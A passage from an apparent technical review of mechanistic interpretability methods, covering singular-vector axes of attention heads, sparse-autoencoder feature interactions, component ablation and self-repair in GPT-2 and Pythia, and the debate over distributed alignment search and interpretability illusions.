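The OV matrix of head 9.7 gives better support for using singular vectors as axes. One of its top two singular vectors raises the logits of "they" and "their", and the other raises those of "he" and "his". The two singular values, 9.23 and 8.87, are only 4% apart, so the vectors could easily have been arbitrary mixtures of these directions. This head comes from a table of selected examples, but it shows that a small gap between singular values doesn't always mix the directions.

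Ahmad, Joshi and Modi also changed gender-related components in several heads at once, setting each to its average value for the opposite gender. This switched 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the singular values raised these figures to 100% and 67%. They applied the changes directly to the final residual stream, so the results show that the components can affect the model's answer, but not that later heads read them.

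### Axes learned from activations

A sparse autoencoder provides axes that don't depend on any one head. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions $d_m$ from its dictionary, with strengths $a_m$. The directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be far more of them than the stream has dimensions. If we write both stream vectors this way, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

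$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} a_m(i)\, a_n(j)\; d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n + \text{bias and error terms}$$

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) calls this query-key attribution and applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two kinds of feature interaction contributed to the attention: a "Mary" feature at the attending token interacted with a "token after Mary" feature at the attended one, and features for names of aunts and uncles interacted with each other. The cross terms between the two kinds were weak.

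The weak cross terms rule out a single direction. If the head read only one direction on each side, it would reduce each feature to one number, and every entry in the table of contributions would be a product of two such numbers. With two matching pairs that add 2 each, the product of the cross terms would have to be 4, so neither could be 0. The head must therefore use at least two directions for this one attention score. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification, since several other interactions also contribute, including a constant term in the query that favours names in general.

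In a similar prompt about an "Aunt Sally", removing the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of the relevant heads (between 3 and 10% of all heads) stopped the model from repeating "Sally", and it predicted common names for aunts instead. When the attention of all the other heads was frozen, removing the features from fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that other heads had been compensating. The experiment shows that the features matter to this group of heads, but it doesn't measure what share of any one head's score they account for.

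A long list of feature pairs doesn't necessarily mean that a head reads many directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found that autoencoders trained on IOI activations from GPT-2 small tended to split a property with two values into many features without a clear meaning, which inflates the count. The autoencoders also tended to miss a property when another had a slightly larger magnitude, which lowers the count. The rank of the table of contributions is less sensitive to splitting than the number of large entries. If one feature becomes ten nearly parallel ones, the table gains nine rows, but all ten are roughly proportional. Neither the rank nor the number of large entries can correct for a feature missing from the dictionary.

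The weights of a head can also merge features that are separate in the residual stream. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in the same model that helps to select answers to multiple-choice questions. The head also attends to relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogue, using different features each time. These features are nearly perpendicular in the stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. The autoencoder finds many features, even though the head may be carrying out one operation.

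Luger and colleagues suspect that the answer-selection head's operation can't be reduced to a few directions. They contrast this head with one that clearly has three unrelated behaviours, linking the two parts of a year, the parts of a long word, and successive line breaks. The queries, keys and outputs for these behaviours form separate clusters, so one could study each behaviour on its own. The answer-selection head's activations instead form one continuous cloud.

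A third head attends from a country to a city outside it. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed four cities from the named country and one foreign city, it attended most to the foreign city. Each country's query had a negative cosine similarity with the keys of its own cities (−0.47 on average) and a similarity near zero with the keys of other cities. One direction could not produce this pattern even for two countries, because if both countries' queries had nonzero products with the keys of their own cities, they would also have nonzero products with the keys of each other's cities.

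Luger and colleagues guess that most such operations may fit in two to six dimensions, while some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. If so, rank-one pieces would be the wrong unit, whichever axes were chosen.

### Axes for a chosen property

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the researcher names. They collect queries $q$ and keys $k$ in cases where the property matches and in cases where it doesn't, keeping other factors the same as far as possible. They then subtract the averages:

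$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\,]$$

The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give directions for that property in the head's query and key spaces. Lee and colleagues count how many it takes to cover 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. In heads they trained on artificial data, this count matched the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the properties.

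They applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads pick out items of a requested category from a list, and each category, such as fruits or animals, gave a matrix of rank one. This would be expected if the query for "fruits" is nearly the same on every prompt, because $\Delta C$ is then close to that query multiplied by a difference between average keys, which always has rank one. Swapping the parts of two keys that lie in the combined subspace of five categories moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other.

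A second, more informative task put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them. The heads used both the order of the object-box pairs and the identity of the object. Order usually took two or three directions, and identity nine or ten. The number of directions levelled off as Lee and colleagues added objects, so it doesn't simply reflect how many objects the prompts contain. The low counts from IOI, which has only two candidates, may therefore not carry over to tasks like this one.

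Swapping either the order directions or the identity directions between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Up to 13 directions account for these two properties, but part of the attention score still came from outside both subspaces. That part may depend on other properties, because the method can only find properties that a researcher thinks to contrast.

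## Removing or keeping one component at a time

We can delete individual singular components of an OV matrix even if its singular vectors match the model's features only roughly. Merullo and colleagues deleted components of GPT-2 small's inhibition heads one at a time, and no single deletion did much damage. In a second experiment, they deleted all but one component in every inhibition head, and the remaining components preserved nearly half the effect. To judge how much signal a single component carries, we need to know exactly what each edit removes and how the rest of the model can mask or add to the damage.

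### Deleting a component from the weights

The edit starts from the head's OV matrix, $W_{OV} = U S V^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the singular values. Setting one value $s_k$ to zero gives $S'$, and one can then rebuild the head's two weight matrices:

$$W_O' = U\sqrt{S'}, \qquad W_V' = V\sqrt{S'}$$

The product $W_O' W_V'^\top$ is the original OV matrix minus the piece $s_k u_k v_k^\top$. The query and key weights stay the same, so on the same input the head attends to the same tokens as before. But it no longer passes anything on through component $k$.

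Another method leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts $u_k u_k^\top o$ from the head's output $o$ while the model runs. The output directions are perpendicular, so this removes component $k$ and leaves the other 63 intact. The two methods differ only in how they treat the fixed offset that GPT-2 adds to every value vector. Because the attention weights sum to one, this offset adds the same vector to the head's output on every prompt. The subtraction also removes that vector's part along $u_k$, while zeroing $s_k$ can leave it in. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi avoid this difference by including the offset in the OV matrix before decomposing it.

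Where the edit is made matters more. Suppose head 8.6 has written 2.0 along some direction at the final token, and everything else in the residual stream sums to 1.0 along that direction.

| Edit | Amount head 9.9 reads | Amount other later components read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Delete the component from head 8.6's output | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Delete head 8.6's contribution from head 9.9's input only | 1.0 | 3.0 |
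| Project the direction out of the whole stream | 0 | 0 |

Projecting the direction out of the whole residual stream also deletes what other components wrote along it, so it can't measure head 8.6's contribution. Editing only head 9.9's input is the cleanest test of a single connection. Wang and colleagues found the inhibition heads by making this kind of edit to the mover heads' queries.

Merullo and colleagues edited the head's own weights, which changes the input to every later component at every token position. This makes little difference to their measure, because they recorded head 9.9's attention, which nothing after layer 8 can affect.

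### What the inhibition heads lose

For each inhibition head, Merullo and colleagues zeroed the singular value of the component with the highest composition score against head 9.9. This generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, or about 0.05 to 0.10 from an average of about 0.7 in the intact model, but deleting head 7.3's component had little effect. They also deleted the other components one at a time, and found that one or two components accounted for most of each head's effect.

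The second experiment edited all four heads at once and kept a single component in each.

| Components kept in each inhibition head | Average inhibition score |
|---|---|
| All 64 | 0.7 |
| The one with the highest composition score | 0.3 |
| The one with the largest singular value | 0.04 |

Assuming the score would be close to zero without the inhibition heads, the best-scoring components have a retained share of about 43%. The assumption is reasonable because Wang and colleagues found that the inhibition heads' position and name signals account for all of the movers' average preference for the correct name.

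Keeping only four of the 256 components preserves 43% of the score, compared with less than 2% if all components mattered equally. The control that keeps the components with the largest singular values preserves only about 6%, so choosing any direction the head can write to strongly would not have done as well. The composition score therefore identified components that matter. But removing the other 252 components still loses more than half of the score, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that one direction per head carries most of the signal.

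Undoing the softmax makes the results of the two experiments look more alike. If only the two names received attention, a score of 0.7 would correspond to a gap of 1.73 between their attention scores before the softmax. Lowering the score by 7 to 14% would reduce that gap by 10 to 20%, and a score of 0.3 would correspond to 36% of the gap. Three effective components at 10 to 20% each would supply 30 to 60% of the gap, which is consistent with the 36% left when only the best components remain. This calculation is rough, because it applies the softmax curve to averages over many prompts and ignores the attention that other tokens get. It still suggests that the components together supply about a third to a half of the gap.

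The 7 to 14% is a fraction of the whole score, to which all four heads contribute, so it is not the removal share for any one head. Calculating that share would also require deleting each entire head and measuring the drop. If each head supplied 25% of the gap, losing 10 to 20% of the gap would mean losing 40 to 80% of one head's contribution. If head 8.6 supplied half the gap, the same loss would be 20 to 40% of its contribution.

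The other components probably carry the name signal, among other things. One direction could hardly represent that signal, which accounted for roughly 30% of the effect on the logits in the 2022 experiments. Some heads may also split the position signal across two components. Adding the deleted components back one at a time, in order of their effect, and recording the score each time would show whether the rest of the effect depends on a few more directions or many.

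Merullo and colleagues also edited Pythia-160m, which has checkpoints from every 1,000 training steps. They took component 6.6.2 from the finished model and subtracted it from head 6.6 at earlier checkpoints, which weakened inhibition. Adding it strengthened inhibition. This ties the component to the behaviour in a second model, but the drop after subtraction could overstate what the component contributed at a given checkpoint. If the head had learned only part of the component by then, subtracting all of it would leave a negative copy of the rest.

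### Zero, mean or resampled values

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, perhaps because later components depend on a head's average output as a roughly constant input. They therefore replaced outputs with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept part of the signal, because each of those sentences repeats a name. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, which preserves grammatical information unrelated to the task.

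Zero is a fairly sensible replacement value for the inhibition components. Merullo and colleagues found that their outputs fall on opposite sides of zero in the two name orders. If the two sides are about equally far from zero and the prompts are balanced, the mean is also near zero, so zeroing a component has nearly the same effect as replacing it with its mean. The two methods differ more for a component that writes 5 in one order and 3 in the other. Replacing it with its mean of 4 removes only the information about order, while zeroing it also removes the 4 that both orders share.

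The scale that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses for interventions makes the difference precise. If a component has the value $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on the partner prompt with the opposite answer, replacing it with $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

The original value gives a dose of +1, the partner's value gives −1, and their midpoint gives 0. If the original value is 2.5 and the partner's is −1.5, zeroing the component gives a dose of −0.25, slightly past the midpoint. If the values are 0.7 and 0.3, zeroing gives −2.5, far past the −1 of a complete swap, even though the component moved by only 0.7.

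Mean ablation has a similar problem on pairs with little contrast. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu calculated the doses for two mover heads in GPT-2 small. The median dose was almost exactly neutral for both heads, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of pairs for head 9.9 and 40% for head 9.6.

Resampling replaces a component's value with its value from another prompt. With only two possible answers, a randomly chosen prompt has the same answer about half the time, so the replacement changes very little. The rest of the time it has the opposite answer, and the replacement amounts to a full swap. The average effect may look like that of removing the component, even though the component was removed on hardly any individual prompt. Paired prompts avoid this because the researcher can set the component to the midpoint between its two values in each pair.

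### Layer normalisation

Deleting a component also changes the length of the residual stream vector, so layer normalisation rescales everything the other components wrote. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the effect for a head in the last layer, where only the final normalisation can respond. Let $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ be the number it divides by before and after the ablation. Then

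$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

where $\Delta\text{direct}$ is the change in what the head itself adds to the logit. Suppose the logit is 10, the head adds 0.5 of it, and the divisor falls by about 2%, so that $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$. The existing logit then grows by 0.2, while the lost contribution counts for 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.31, and almost 40% of the loss is hidden even though no other head or MLP has changed its output.

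The divisor usually falls when a head is ablated, because the head's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda ablated head 11.2 of Pythia-160m on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The divisor fell on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. For another last-layer head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it.

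Across many layers and models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They call this a rough indication, because the fractions varied so much that they had to cap each one between 0 and 100%. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation it examined to normalisation. The two figures come from very different edits. Rushing and Nanda replaced a whole head's output, while Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu changed one or two MLP neurons to their values on a partner prompt, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream.

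When a single component is deleted, rescaling probably has little effect on head 9.9. If the divisor at the final token fell by 2%, the rest of the head's query would grow by 2%, and so would the part of the gap that comes from it, which is minor compared with a loss of 10 to 20%. Rescaling may matter more when only one component per head is kept, because that deletes 252 components. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the divisor at its original value, editing only selected paths, or avoiding zero ablation. Holding the divisor fixed is easy to add to either experiment.

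### Matched controls

A drop in the head's effect after deleting a chosen direction is weak evidence that the direction matters unless deleting other directions causes a smaller drop. The controls should delete the same number of directions and remove a similar amount of the head's output. The amount is easy to get wrong because a random direction in the full 768-dimensional stream contains on average only 1/768 of the squared length of a head's output, or about 4% of its length. Deleting almost any direction the head uses would therefore have a larger effect than deleting a random one.

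A random direction within the head's 64-dimensional output space is a better control. Deleting it removes, on average, 1/64 of the output's squared length, but the chosen component may still be several times larger than the random one. A fair control uses directions along which the head writes about as much as it does along the chosen direction on the same prompts. Alternatively, one can scale the two deletions so that they change the output by the same length.

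Merullo and colleagues compare a component with the others in the same head, which controls for the number of components but not their size. Using the component with the largest singular value as a control helps, but that component could be almost inactive on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used much stricter matching for whole heads. They tested whether removing GPT-2 small's three mover heads reveals their backups specifically, or whether any equally damaging removal would do the same. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the movers in damage to the task, total change to the model's output, and depth. They then ranked the remaining heads by how much more each mattered after the removal.

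A ranking's score is the chance that it places a known backup head above a head that is not a backup, so guessing would score 0.5. Removing the real movers gave 0.94, and removing the matched sets gave 0.40. The same design could be used for directions, by searching for components that change the output as much as 8.6.2 does on the same prompts and checking whether deleting them also affects head 9.9.

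Loss on ordinary text can be used to check for general damage. Gong and colleagues measured this damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the predicted next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they shift. On unrelated text, the divergence was 0.09 after removing the movers and their eight documented backups, compared with 0.24 after removing the movers and eight random heads. Removing the random set did more damage outside the task, which would make its effect on the task harder to interpret.

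This check needs care with inhibition heads because they are also useful outside IOI. Merullo and colleagues found them active on web text in lists such as "serotonin, dopamine, and", where the model should avoid repeating an item. If an inhibition component helps prevent repetition, as they think, deleting it could increase the loss on such lists. Reporting the loss separately for lists and other text would be more informative. An increase only on lists would support their account, while an equal increase everywhere would suggest that the edit damages the model in general.

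### Parallel heads

Four inhibition heads send similar signals to the movers, so when an experiment edits one, the other three still send theirs. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace this problem to the first systematic head ablations. In 2019, researchers removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most of them hardly mattered. But two heads that do the same job behave like the inputs of an OR gate, so both look unimportant when they are removed one at a time.

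Small effects from single deletions are therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. In head 7.3, the exception, the component may contribute little, or the other inhibition heads may supply enough of the same signal to hide its loss. Deleting the best component from all four heads, then from every combination of three, would help to separate these explanations. If 7.3's component matters only when the others are missing, deleting it should have a larger effect as more of the others are deleted.

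Keeping one component in each head avoids part of this problem, because it edits all the inhibition heads together. Selecting components jointly still leaves some of the problem. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi trained masks over all components at once, but the training objective rewards switching components off. If two components carry the same signal, training favours keeping only one. The 8.7% of components that their masks kept for IOI are thus closer to a sufficient set for the task than to a list of everything the model uses.

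### Self-repair

Deleting one head looks harmless when parallel heads were already sending the same signal. Self-repair hides more of the damage, because later components change their output after the deletion. Gong and colleagues measured both parallel signalling and self-repair on the movers. The intact model favoured the correct name by 2.57 logits on their prompts, and removing all three movers lowered this to 2.29. After that removal, the direct contribution of the eight documented backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. The loss from removing the movers and backups together was 1.9 times the sum of the losses from removing each group separately.

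To confirm that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the movers again but held the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. This test isolates the backups' response to the removal, because their original contribution stays in place. Gong and colleagues also repeated the ablations with the layer-normalisation divisors held at their original values. The documented backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so normalisation explains only a small part of that growth.

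This later repair cannot affect head 9.9's attention. When a component of head 8.6 or 8.10 is deleted, only the layer 8 MLP could respond before layer 9. For heads 7.3 and 7.9, the layer 7 MLP and all the layer 8 heads, including two inhibition heads, could respond as well. That might partly explain why deleting 7.3's component does so little, but it can't be a general rule, since deleting 7.9's component does lower the score. Deleting 7.3's component while holding layer 8 at its original outputs would test this explanation.

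Self-repair also varies a great deal from one token to the next, so a single correction factor for it would be unreliable. Rushing and Nanda measured it on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that the same head was sometimes barely repaired and sometimes repaired by more than it had contributed, in which case removing it improved the prediction. They also report informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, which suggests that not all kinds of head have backups.

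The amount of repair also changes with model size, which complicates comparisons between models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* splits the repair into three parts: weaker suppression by some later heads, larger contributions from other components, and changes in the final normalisation. The suppressing heads lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict, and they lower it less when the movers contribute less. Removing ten heads that retrieve the name in GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from the other components.

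The same paper compared Pythia models after removing enough heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model ended slightly above its original margin, while the 12-billion-parameter model lost 0.38 logits. This is partly because the small model has more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2. If a researcher measured removal share on the final answer, a direction with the same direct effect in both models would therefore have a share near zero in the small model and around three quarters in the large one.

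### Counterweights that were already there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that most apparent self-repair comes from later components that always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, not from backups that do nothing until another component fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu call these components counterweights. When an ablation weakens the signal, the opposition weakens too, which looks like help. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ even though no backup has switched on.

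A simple ablation can't tell these accounts apart because it compares only two states of the model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu instead changed the signal in steps. If the dose of the upstream signal is $\lambda$, their account predicts that a later component contributes

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The term $\text{own}$ doesn't depend on the signal. A negative $\gamma$ means the component offsets the signal, and a positive $\gamma$ means it passes the signal on. A backup that switches on only after a failure would instead stay flat at first, then rise.

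On true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 later directions tested had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 had a typical error of 9% of a component's range when tested at the half steps in between. This shows that the response is smooth, though other smooth curves might fit as well. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off and the lines no longer fit.

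They then repeated the test on IOI in GPT-2 small. They gradually swapped the outputs of movers 9.6 and 9.9 between 300 pairs of prompts with the names exchanged, and measured the published circuit's ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven responded linearly, and all seven counteracted the movers. Head 10.7, which attends back to the name the model is about to predict and lowers that name's logit, had by far the strongest response, with a slope of −0.89. The next largest slope was −0.13.

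Two of the other three heads barely responded. The response of the third, head 11.10, first fell and then rose. This head received much of its signal through head 10.7, and when Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu swapped the output of 10.7 along with the movers, the response of 11.10 became a straight line too.

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but their results partly support this account. The documented backups already contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model, and their response grew gradually as more movers were removed. However, the average could rise gradually even if individual heads switch on abruptly at different points. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* doesn't rule this out, and it tested only a few kinds of signal. The evidence seems strong that the seven heads oppose the signal before any ablation, but it is less clear that this explains all self-repair.

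The weights might predict a component's response if that response is a fixed property of the model. For each of the ten heads, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu measured how closely the movers' output directions align with the head's query, key and value weights, using the composition score for the query side. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the measured slopes was 0.82 for queries, −0.25 for keys and −0.26 for values. This result makes sense if the movers mainly affect where later heads attend from the final token, which is what query composition does.

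With only ten heads, the correlation could be due to chance, although a value this high would be unlikely if the weights were irrelevant. The alignment predicts how strongly a head responds, but not whether it opposes the signal or passes it on. The swap changed the output of the movers, which come one step after the inhibition heads, so it does not show what compensates when an inhibition head loses a component. Applying the same graded change to 8.6.2 and recording head 9.9's attention at each level would test that directly.

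## Swapping activations along a learned direction

Swapping activations tests what information a component carries, while deleting the component shows only how much a downstream head loses without it. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces part of an activation with its value from a second prompt, and checks whether the answer changes to match the second prompt. A program can also use this test to search for a direction, adjusting it until swapping along it changes the answer as much as possible. Swapping along a direction found this way can have a larger effect than swapping the entire activation, so some of the effect may come from the search rather than the model's normal computation.

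### Patching along a direction

Take two IOI prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names. The model answers the base prompt, and the source prompt supplies the replacement values. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations on the two prompts at the same layer and token. Ordinary activation patching replaces all of $h_b$ with $h_s$. Patching along a unit vector $d$ replaces only the part that lies on that line:

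$$h' = h_b + (d^\top h_s - d^\top h_b)\, d$$

The bracketed term is a single number, the difference between the two prompts' activations along $d$. The patch adds that multiple of $d$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $d$ unchanged. If the activations don't differ along $d$, the patch does nothing.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns $d$ by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. It starts from a random direction and runs the patched model on a batch of prompt pairs. A loss measures how far the model's answers are from those that would be correct if the name order had come from the source prompt. The search then changes $d$ slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, trained $d$ to lower the logit difference when the two prompts have opposite name orders and to raise it when they have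 the same order. The search takes little compute. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, trained a direction with 200 pairs and 100 updates in less than a minute on one graphics processor.

DAS doesn't require knowing which heads perform the task, so it also works in models without a known circuit. But the loss depends only on the answer, so it can't distinguish a direction the model uses from one that has an effect only when patched.

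### Two measures of a swap

The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) is the share of the model's preference for the correct name that the patch removes, averaged over prompts:

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference with the patch}}{\text{logit difference without it}}$$

At 0% the patch has no effect, at 100% the model scores the two names equally, and at 200% the repeated name leads by as much as the correct name did before the patch. A negative value means the patch increased the correct name's lead. Interchange accuracy is the share of prompts on which the patch makes the model rank the repeated name above the correct one.

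Two patches can have the same FLDD but different interchange accuracies. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on every prompt. A patch that lowers it to 1 everywhere has an FLDD of 75% and an interchange accuracy of 0%. A patch that lowers it to −2 on half the prompts and does nothing on the rest also has an FLDD of 75%, but its interchange accuracy is 50%. FLDD is also sensitive to prompts on which the model had little initial preference. If a patch takes the difference from 0.2 to −0.8, the FLDD for that prompt is 500%.

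In this task, a perfect swap of the position signal should lower the logit difference by less than 200%, because both prompts repeat the same name and the name signal still opposes the change. In the 2022 experiments, reversing only the position signal from all four inhibition heads lowered the average logit difference by 128%.

### How a swap can switch on an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can pass this test even if the model never uses it. Their example is a linear network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden coordinates and then into one output:

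$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first coordinate varies with the input, but the output ignores it, so they call it causally disconnected. The second coordinate could change the output, but it is 0 for every input, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries the signal. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the swaps give these results:

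| Swapped part | Hidden coordinates | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Everything except that direction | (3, −2, 5) | 1 |
| Everything | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping along the diagonal between the first and second coordinates has the full effect, even though swapping either coordinate alone has none. The two inputs differ along the diagonal only because the first coordinate goes from 1 to 5. The patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$, which sets the second coordinate to 2, a value it never has in normal use. The output weight doubles this value, which increases the output by 4, the full effect.

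Swapping everything except the diagonal leaves the output at 1, so the diagonal appears to be both necessary and sufficient. The third coordinate gives the same pair of results, so swapping a direction and then swapping the remainder doesn't distinguish the diagonal from the third coordinate.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in many MLPs between two communicating heads. GPT-2's MLPs have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. An MLP's input weights carry most of the stream's information into the neurons, including signals that only later heads use, and its output weights can write along almost any direction of the stream. The neurons therefore usually contain one direction that varies with the signal but has no effect, and another that could write the signal but hardly varies.

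### The test in GPT-2 small

The layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small lies between the inhibition heads and the movers, and has no significant role in the 2022 circuit. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in this MLP's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the final token. They also computed a third direction without DAS, by averaging the gradient of the gap between the three mover heads' attention scores for the two names. Moving the residual stream along this direction shifts the heads' attention fastest. They tested the trained directions on names, objects and sentence templates absent from the training data.

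| Swapped part | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient direction in the stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

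The readable part of the direction in the MLP is what remains after removing the component that the output weights map to zero, and those weights map at least three quarters of the neurons' dimensions to zero. In the residual stream, the readable part is the component within the 192 dimensions that the three name mover heads use to compute their queries.

Swapping all the MLP neurons slightly strengthens the correct answer, but swapping one learned direction removes nearly half the preference for it. As in the three-coordinate example, the unreadable part of that direction has no effect by itself, but dropping it reduces the FLDD to 13.5%. The unreadable part differs more between the two name orders than the readable part does. After the patch, the MLP writes strongly along the movers' gradient direction, where it wrote little before. When Makelov and colleagues gave the MLP random weights,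 DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect, so finding such a direction is weak evidence about what this MLP has learned.

The direction learned in the residual stream depends much less on its unreadable part. Its cosine similarity with the gradient direction is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and the inhibition heads write along it. Makelov and colleagues conclude that it represents the name order faithfully. They consider the residual stream a safer place to patch because earlier components can affect later layers at that token only through it. The result doesn't isolate any one head's contribution, though, because the stream contains the output of every earlier component.

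### The reply

Wu and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that the correct direction in the three-coordinate network would fail the readable-part test. The output depends only on the component along $(0, 2, 1)$, so the readable part of the third coordinate, $(0, 0, 1)$, is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector in place of $d$ raises the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the full effect.

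That figure depends on leaving the vector at a length of 0.45. At unit length, which the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the full effect returns. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, which looks like an error. Even with rescaling, the test can't separate the two directions in this network, because the readable part of the diagonal also gives 5 at unit length. The network has one output number, so all directions that affect it have the same readable part once rescaled. The test can make this distinction in GPT-2's MLP, whose output has 768 dimensions.

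The broader argument is still persuasive. Prompts change activations partly along directions that later components ignore, and the direction that carries a real signal need not be orthogonal to those. Wu and colleagues therefore call the phenomenon "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". They also point out that rotating the three-coordinate network's coordinates gives another valid description, in which the diagonal can be the coordinate that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged this, but in GPT-2 the equivalent rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues' case thus depends on treating the MLP as a separate unit, which seems reasonable because the model computes the MLP's output separately.

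Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from IOI. They interpret an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, and report that DAS reached about 85% on a reasoning task in the language model Alpaca. They object to FLDD because lowering the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a decrease of about 50%. That example requires a model with almost no preference between the names. At the typical IOI logit difference of 3.5, a 46.7% decrease cuts the odds in favour of the correct name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components share this signal, so three contributions of that size would change the answer even if one alone can't.

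If the MLP contains no relevant structure, that agrees with Makelov and colleagues' account of its normal role, but it also makes it more important to explain how swapping one direction in the MLP removes nearly half the preference.

The objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also trained directions in GPT-2 XL to change facts, such as the city where the model places the Eiffel Tower. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction only has to produce one known answer and would probably fail on other facts. The experiment still shows that these directions exist, but it is a poor test of DAS as a way to find general variables.

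Wu and colleagues then ran DAS at other sites on the IOI task. Interchange accuracy was about 11% in the stream entering layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads, and 69% in the stream after the layer. This rise fits the known role of heads 8.6 and 8.10. But accuracy was 0% for each of the layer's heads alone and below 20% for 8.6 and 8.10 together. They conclude that the position signal is distributed across heads.

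Interchange accuracy is weak evidence for that conclusion. A head that supplies 40% of the preference on every prompt scores 0%, the same as a head that supplies nothing, because swapping it alone never reverses the answer. Measuring FLDD for each head would show how much of the preference each one supplies.

### What the answer concedes

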